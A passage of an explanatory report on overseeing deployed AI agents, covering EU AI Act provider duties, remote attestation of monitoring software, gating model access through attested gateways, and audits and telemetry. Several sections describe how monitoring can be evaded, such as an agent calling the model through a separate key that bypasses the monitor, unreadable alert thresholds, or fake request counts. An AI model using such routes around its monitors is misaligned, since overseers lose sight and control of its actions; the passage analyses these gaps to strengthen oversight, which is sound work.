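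### When a customer or integrator becomes the provider

A company can take on the provider's duties for a system that another company built. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* lists three ways this can happen: the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

If the customer's HR department started using the invoice agent to rank job applicants, the customer would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The integrator would then have to give the customer technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing.

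But the integrator doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. One sentence in its terms could leave the customer with all the provider's duties and little of the information needed to meet them. Providers of high-risk systems must also have written agreements with their suppliers about information and technical access, but an integrator that had ruled out such uses might refuse to sign.

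The requirement for a written agreement exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. A company that built a recruitment system on a downloaded open-weight model would therefore seem to need an agreement with a developer that may not know the company exists.

According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines in June 2026 on responsibilities along the supply chain and on substantial modification. Until those guidelines are final, integrators and customers should agree in writing on who would be the provider for each use they expect.

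### Voluntary guidance in the United States

*Baseline Security Controls*, from the American research organisation RAND, covers most of the technical measures in this area. It recommends giving each application its own access token with the fewest possible permissions, limiting the model's access to internal services, and monitoring how people and programs use the model. It also recommends encrypting data during processing and using sandboxes.

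RAND's recommendations have no legal force. They distinguish between AI in products for outside users and AI in a company's internal work, but they don't divide the recommended tasks among the developer, host, integrator and customer. The invoice agent fits both categories, since the integrator sells it and the customer uses it internally. Two companies could both follow the recommendations and still disagree about who should monitor the agent.

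### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets an outsider check which software started on a distant machine. This provides technical evidence that a control is running, which a written assignment of responsibility does not. Remote attestation often accompanies confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's operator can't easily read it.

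Suppose a bank runs a monitor in its own cloud account, and the developer of the bank's model wants to know that it is the approved version. They could arrange the check as follows:

1. **Agree on the software.** The developer and the bank approve one version of the monitor. They calculate its expected measurement, a short number that depends on every part of the software.
2. **Measure it.** When the bank starts a protected virtual machine, the hardware measures the first software it loads. Each part then measures the next before starting it.
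3. **Ask for proof.** The developer's checking service sends the machine a new random number, which prevents the bank from replaying an old answer.
4. **Sign the answer.** The processor signs the measurement, the random number and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. It uses a secret signing key that should never leave the hardware.
5. **Check it.** The service uses the chip manufacturer's certificate to verify the signature. It then checks the random number and compares the measurement with the approved one.
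6. **Release a key.** If everything matches, a key service sends the monitor the key to the bank's stored conversations, encrypted so that only this virtual machine can open it. If anything differs, the monitor doesn't get the key.

The measurements form a chain. If *H* is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, practically unique number, then each new component *c* updates the running measurement *m*:

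*m*ₙ = *H*(*m*ₙ₋₁, *H*(*c*ₙ))

Changing any component changes every later value, so the bank can't replace one part of the monitor and still get the approved result.

The measurement has to include the monitor's settings as well as its program. Otherwise, the bank could run the approved monitor with an alert threshold so high that it never raises a flag. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show that it works well, so the developer and the bank still need to inspect the monitor's source code, test it, or trust somebody who has. A measurement taken at startup may also miss a later attack that changes the program in memory.

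Attestation depends on trusting the chip manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. Researchers with physical access have extracted the keys that sign attestations. In a public cloud, the bank would need the cloud company's help to do this. In its own data centre, the bank already has physical access, so attestation is weaker evidence for an outsider who doesn't trust the bank.

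Customers can use the same method to check a developer, for instance to confirm what OpenAI's Private Safety Processing reports about them. Tetali writes in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that OpenAI is exploring remote attestation and related technologies to support safeguards without routine human access to data, and lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

Confidential computing can also make monitoring harder. *Introducing OpenPCC* (Mortensen, 2025) presents a standard that hides prompts and responses from every participant, including the company hosting the model, and makes users anonymous. Mortensen's company sells a service based on it. A filter inside the protected machine could still check a single request, but the host would be unable to do most monitoring across sessions because users are anonymous.

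### A genuine monitor with nothing to report

Suppose the bank's monitor passes every check, but a programmer has given the invoice agent a separate key for calling the model directly. The agent's requests never enter the storage that the monitor reads. The agent could change 12,000 invoices while the developer kept receiving valid proof that the approved monitor was running.

Another bank might send all its agents' traffic through the monitor and never open the alerts. Attestation could show that the software created a report at 11 p.m. on Friday, but not that anyone read it before Monday. A signed record that somebody opened the report would help a little, though they might not have read it.

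Attestation addresses only the risk that a party substitutes or alters the software. Someone still has to check that the software receives the right data and that people respond to what it finds.

### Giving model access only to attested systems

The developer or cloud company hosting the model could close the first gap by accepting requests only from a gateway that records each one for the monitor. The bank would send all its traffic through this gateway. After checking the gateway and monitor programs, the host would give the gateway a temporary access token. The invoice agent's direct key would stop working because the host would reject requests without a token.

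This would give customers something close to OpenAI's Control Room, with the check at the model and out of the agent's reach. It would also fail closed. If the bank removed the monitor, its agents would lose access when the current token expired.

The arrangement would still cover only one host's models, and it wouldn't stop scripts already running or show that anyone had read the alerts.

The most immediate problem would be reliability. A checking service that worked 99.9% of the time would be down for almost nine hours a year. Tokens valid for an hour would let agents keep working through short outages, but a customer that switched off its monitor could also keep using the model until its current token expired. Tokens that lasted longer would reduce interruptions but extend the time a customer could run the model unmonitored.

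Updates would also be harder, because every security patch changes the measurement and the host would have to approve the new version before the bank could use it. If a serious flaw appeared on a Saturday, the bank might have to choose between running vulnerable software and stopping its agents. The host could approve patches in advance or accept both the old and new versions for a few days, but it would need staff to do this for every monitor its customers used.

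Customers could reasonably object to a supplier gaining control over their security software. The host could favour its own monitor or delay approval of a competitor's. An independent body could approve monitors instead, though customers would then depend on that body's speed and judgement.

This key-release method seems like too much trouble for an ordinary office agent. It makes more sense for the most capable models, or for agents that can move money or change critical systems. Developers also have a commercial reason to try it when a closed model runs in a customer's data centre, because it can help protect the weights from theft. It would not work for models whose weights are already public, because the customer can run them without a key.

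### Contracts, audits and telemetry

Attestation would be one of several kinds of evidence. Telemetry here means data that a control automatically sends to the developer about its operation, such as the number of sessions checked.

| Evidence | What it proves | Who can rely on it | How the customer might object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | A company promised to run the control | The other company in the contract | It may be liable for failures it couldn't prevent |
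| Audit | The control worked in the cases and period the auditor examined | Anyone who receives the report and trusts the auditor | Audits cost money and may expose confidential records |
| Telemetry | The control reported a certain amount of activity | The developer, if the customer can't falsify the reports | Even simple counts reveal something about its business |
| Attestation | Approved software started on genuine hardware | Anyone who can check the signature and trusts the chip manufacturer | It may lose access through an outage or a late approval |

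A contract can require things that no chip can measure, such as having someone on duty at weekends, and it gives the other side a remedy if a promise is broken. Outsiders whom an agent harms may not be able to use that remedy, because they aren't parties to the contract. Mortensen writes that "contractual promises will be broken", though that argument helps a company selling a technical alternative.

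Audits can examine people as well as software, but what an auditor finds depends on the method. If a bank turned off its monitor for two weeks, an auditor who checked the settings on one random day of the year would have about a 4% chance of catching it. An auditor who compared a full year of logs with the host's bills would be far more likely to notice.

Logs also don't prove that an agent was allowed to do what it did. *AI governance shifts toward provable control* (Nashawaty, 2026) reports from interviews with two software vendors that companies increasingly need evidence that an agent was authorized to take each action, particularly when one agent passes work to another. An auditor checking the invoice agent would want to see the approved limit of 120 corrections beside the record of what the agent changed.

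Telemetry could provide a simple check on how many requests the monitor covers. The host already has to count requests for billing. If it served one million requests on the bank's account in a month and the monitor reported checking 870,000, then 13% of requests had bypassed the monitor. Neither company would have to read a conversation to find this out. Attestation would make it harder to alter the monitor's count, although the bank could still feed the monitor invented requests. The host could detect those by comparing a coded fingerprint of each request it served with the fingerprints from the monitor.

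This is less strict than refusing access to systems that fail attestation, since it finds missing traffic afterwards. But a reporting outage wouldn't stop anyone's work, and the bank could still patch its software. It is probably the better choice for most customers.

None of this ensures that anyone reads the alerts. An auditor could test whether anyone does by having a practice agent attempt a forbidden change on a copy of the ledger, without warning the security team. If the attempt took place on a Friday evening, the auditor could measure how long it took someone to notice, find the person with authority over the agent, and stop it.
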